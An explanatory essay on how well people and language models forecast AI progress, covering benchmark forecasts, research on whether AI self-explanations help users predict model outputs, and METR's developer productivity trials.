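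If the time horizon had instead doubled every four months, it would have reached 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 hours. In February, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

Todd made the same kind of compromise. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress stayed at the faster rate, so those forecasts were too low. The approach was still sensible, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. Other respondents made the opposite mistake with SWE-bench Verified, expecting scores to keep climbing steeply until the benchmark was nearly solved, which they didn't.

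This fits the scale explanation best, because forecasters extrapolated from older models to newer ones and the rate of improvement had changed. Size alone may not have caused that change.

Todd also mistakenly read benchmark scores linearly, which makes early gains look too small. Some people who forecast Cybench scores wrote only that the benchmark seemed hard, without working out what the recent trend implied.

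Todd hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many panellists with low forecasts agreed. One mathematician on the panel argued that talented teenagers can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium Prize Problem without solving it.

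This argument may involve anthropomorphic expectation. Very few people who win olympiad medals go on to solve a famous open problem, so someone who judged AI by that fact would expect a long delay between winning a medal and solving such a problem. But the doubt can also come from thinking about distribution shift. Known and open problems differ in kind, so a forecaster could reasonably expect skill at one not to carry over to the other. In that case, the mistake was overestimating how much the shift would hurt performance. The written reasons don't show which line of thinking most people followed.

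Forecasts can also be too high when they assume that problems harder for people are harder for AI. One researcher wrote in Epoch AI's analysis that they had thought a FrontierMath score of 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so a model that could do most of the graduate problems might be expected to score about 75%. The result was 40.7%. These difficulty levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer without a full argument.

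The survey's RE-Bench forecasts include one clear case of logical uncertainty. The survey's notes listed the estimated maximum score for each of the benchmark's seven tasks, and these maximums average 1.82, but some respondents forecast a higher overall score. They could have checked their forecast against the average in a minute, although a few may have thought the maximums were wrong.

Some errors had little to do with predicting AI capabilities. Many people forecast low Cybench scores because they wrongly thought companies wouldn't want to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking. Revenue forecasts depended on how many customers would pay as well as on what the models could do.

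All these explanations should be treated with some caution. Only a few dozen of AI Digest's 421 respondents gave reasons, and most of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts were vague. Todd and Cotra wrote their reviews after learning the results, when it is easy to find a reason that fits the error. Their dated forecasts are firm evidence of what they expected, but their explanations of why they expected it are less reliable.

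### What the scores leave out

AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they aren't a random sample. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The group's good forecasts of benchmark results therefore don't show that AI researchers in general would have done as well. However, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

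Forecasters choose whether to review their own records publicly, which is another kind of selection. Todd and Cotra both found that they had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, which is easier to admit when AI's successes are in the news. Grace and colleagues checked for selection in their 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates.

The questions are also closely related. Suppose one forecaster had given the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament the same probabilities as the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be

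0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. That would be overwhelming evidence of a bad forecaster. But better language models raise all four results at once. If they always rose together, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. The truth is somewhere in between. The four misses are good evidence that superforecasters expected too little from language models, but they are closer to one mistake than to four.

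The wording of one question caused a dispute. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. They reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But suppose one panellist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so dramatic that everyone will choose it, and that nobody will otherwise. Both could answer 23%, although they have very different views of the future.

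Critics pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description, according to notes on its *Introducing LEAP*. The critics also objected that even the slowest scenario had AI handling about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. The researchers replied that they had asked only which scenario was the closest match. The dispute doesn't affect the forecasts about FrontierMath or time horizons, which were numbers that anyone can check.

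Those numbers also have problems. METR has few very long tasks, and its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the model having succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score came from a different version of the test than the one respondents had in mind. OpenAI reported 24% on FrontierMath for o3, but the survey's result was based on Epoch AI's own measurements, the best of which was about 19%. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

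Benchmark scores can rise quickly while practical ability lags behind. RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a program with millions of lines of code. Cotra tried to allow for this by predicting everyday achievements for 2026 as well as scores. Cotra chose five pairs of tasks, each with one that AI was given about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one given about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks.

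By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI had clearly reached two of the milestones: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem. AI had probably made a simple story game. It had also produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a well-written paper. No one had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding was still far beyond it. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. But Cotra had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, and two AI models helped with the scoring.

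Todd and most other forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

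## Whether explanations and practice improve predictions

Researchers have tested whether people predict an AI system better after reading its explanations of its own answers or spending more time using it. Explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, and experienced programmers misjudged how much AI was helping them even after many hours of using it.

### How to tell whether an explanation helped

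Simulatability is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs, often after seeing an explanation of them. Researchers test it in two ways. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to an altered version. For example, a person who sees that the model answered "no" to "Do all birds fly?" might be asked to predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?"

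A high score on either test doesn't show that an explanation helped. Most people know that some birds fly and expect a good model to know it too. Researchers therefore need people's accuracy without the explanation, *S*₁, as well as with it, *S*₂. The gain is

Δ = *S*₂ − *S*₁.

Even this can overstate how much an explanation helps, since people who see a question twice may do better the second time just from thinking about it again. A control group that answers twice without an explanation would show how large this effect is.

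In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used the before-and-after design to study which kinds of explanation help users predict a model's behaviour. Later researchers adopted the design for language models.

### People reading GPT-4's explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth reported a test with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The students saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation that GPT-4 had written.

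Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Chance could easily produce a gain that small, and the study had no control group that answered twice without explanations. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The way the researchers altered the question mattered far more than the explanation:

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
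|:---|:---:|:---:|
| A word such as "all" becomes "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Extra facts | 76% | 82% |
| A related term replaces the key term | 76% | 80% |
| A new question written by a language model | 53% | 53% |
| An "if" clause meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |

People were 84% accurate on the first kind of question with explanations and 82% accurate without them. A study that measured only the last column would have made the 84% look like the result of the explanations.

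The students did worse than a coin flip on questions with an "if" clause, such as whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. GPT-4's explanations often didn't address the changed condition, so they gave the students little basis for a prediction.

The students also wrote down the reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could mislead when they contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

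The rise in confidence is a practical problem because people who feel sure they understand a model have less reason to check its answers. In this test, their confidence was a poor sign of accuracy.

### Language models in place of human forecasters

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead. When Hong and Roth did this, explanations seemed to help much more. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for a stronger one, GPT-4.1.

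Much of this gain comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the students had to guess every time. In one test, step-by-step explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 from 48% to 81%. But the share of questions on which it guessed rose from 57% to 91%, and its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. The language model was also a poor substitute for the students. Its yes/no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

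*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) identified a more basic problem. In its experiments, language models predicted how another model would classify texts, such as biographies by occupation. The other model had classified half the texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50%.

The predictors scored above 70% on several sets of texts when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without any of the other model's answers. A score that high required matching at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Presumably the same texts were hard for both models. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions very little.

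The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference either. One method presented words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class "dentist", while another presented "teeth" and "Dentistry" as evidence for it. Both led to an average score of 71% on texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Researchers had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat every real explanation method, although it gave no information about how the other model made its decisions.

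They don't conclude that language models ignore explanations altogether. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. But a study that uses a language model to make the predictions can give a high score to an explanation that barely affected them, or to one that gave away the labels. Such studies need to measure how well the language model predicts without explanations, and to include plenty of cases where the model being explained is wrong. Showing that explanations help people also requires testing them on people.

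A real improvement in predictions doesn't necessarily show that the predictor understands the particular model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict smaller models' answers to questions about short passages. Reading a Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when predicting that model and by an average of 18 points when predicting other models. So about three-quarters of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage, and the rest from information about Llama.

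### Experienced programmers using AI

Practice might teach people things that explanations don't. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 software developers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it.

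The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts for forecasts and offered to pay them for accuracy. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results come to:

| | Minutes with AI |
|:---|:---:|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

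AI made the developers 19% slower, but they finished the trial believing it had made them faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so even the smallest slowdown in that range contradicts all the forecasts.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they used AI and 0.59 when they didn't.

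These were predictions about people working with AI, so an error may not mean that anyone mispredicted the AI's output. A developer could predict a model's code exactly and still underestimate how long it would take to check and correct it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code.

Practice didn't correct them because each developer did a task only once, either with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. To learn the effect of AI from experience, they would have had to record their times over many tasks and allow for differences in difficulty, as the researchers did with a statistical model.

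Distribution shift may explain part of the experts' error. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks, which found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% are about halfway between these. The developers in the new trial worked on projects they knew very well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Their familiarity with the projects and the projects' size probably made AI less useful. The experts had received detailed information about the projects, so if they relied on the earlier results, they didn't adjust enough for these differences. But the trial didn't establish how they arrived at their forecasts.

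### How the picture changed in 2026

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data are an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

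The trial was hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks lowers the measured time savings, so the true savings were probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to do tedious work.

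The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of that trial to avoid having to do them without AI. The developer found a slowdown plausible with the early tools but much less plausible with later ones.

The returning developers' measured time saving of 18% is close to the 24% that the original group had wrongly forecast. Anyone who still expects AI to slow down experienced programmers because of the first trial is therefore probably making the opposite mistake, underestimating how much AI helps.

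Developers may also be able to tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This is only weak evidence because it comes from the same unreliable data.

People's own estimates are much higher than either trial's results. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the first trial, which would suggest that learning about other people's errors can reduce one's own. But they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with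 their work. Nobody measured their actual gains, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which no one had to give up AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This comparison can't show how much AI helps compared with no AI, but it gives a clear result that researchers could use to score forecasts.

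Someone who correctly predicts that AI will speed up coding may still mispredict how much software a company will produce. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity more than software output. With AI agents, the extra code took longer to review and more of it needed revision.

### A forecasting game about GPT-4

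Practice should be more useful when forecasters state probabilities and receive a score. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) offers this kind of practice in an online game. Players see a question and give the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly. The 28 questions range from naming the capital of France to finding the best move in a chess position.

The game scores players by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Developers use the same measure to score a language model's predictions of text. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.69. A results page from Carlini lists players' average loss on each question. The mean of these averages is 1.40, and the average was below 0.69 on only two questions, the one about France and an integration problem.

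This sounds as if most players would have done better by always saying 50%, but a few very confident mistakes can produce the same average. Suppose four out of five players give the actual outcome a 90% chance and the fifth gives it 0.1%. Their average log loss is

0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 6.91 = 1.47,

which is twice as bad as saying 50%. Their average Brier score is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.998 = 0.21,

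which is better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The game's results are therefore good evidence that some players were badly overconfident, but they don't show that a typical player was worse than a coin flip.

Players showed no sign of improving as they played. The average loss was 1.29 on the first 14 questions listed and 1.51 on the last 14, though the later questions may have been harder. The players chose to take part and had no money at stake. Carlini invites players to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. If the existing questions are like that, they are harder to forecast than ordinary requests.

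### Experts and language models as forecasters of experiments

The experts in the METR trial made errors, and it is still unclear whether language models could forecast AI experiments better. On the fine-tuning questions set by Chen, Lee and colleagues, leading models did little better than guessing, while a more structured forecaster did much better. No people answered those questions, so the scores can't be compared with those of experts.

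A fair comparison would give both groups the same descriptions of experiments and score their probabilities the same way. The experiments would also have to be newer than the language models' training data. The training data of a model trained in 2026 may include reports of METR's first trial, and the model could then recall the slowdown instead of predicting it.

### Which causes feedback could reduce

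Feedback should help most with distribution shift, provided it comes from the kind of case the forecaster has to predict. Someone who had seen a few results from large, mature software projects would probably have expected less from AI in METR's first trial. But such results go out of date quickly. Feedback can also correct errors from scale effects only after someone has built and tested the larger model.

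The kind of experience people have with AI seems to affect anthropomorphic expectation more than the amount does. He, Shorrer and Xia found no clear benefit from general experience with AI, but in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people who saw their AI partner's actual scores corrected much of their overestimate. Changing how a product looks may also help, as Dreyfuss and Raux found when they presented an AI as an impersonal "black box".

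Explanations can reduce logical uncertainty by giving forecasters conclusions they haven't worked out themselves. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, GPT-5-mini had to predict how another model would answer a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. It first predicted a date. After reading in the other model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning gave GPT-5-mini a conclusion it had failed to draw from a passage it already had.

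If the only way to work out a system's answer is to carry out its full computation, no short explanation will let a forecaster predict it, but feedback could still make the forecaster less overconfident.
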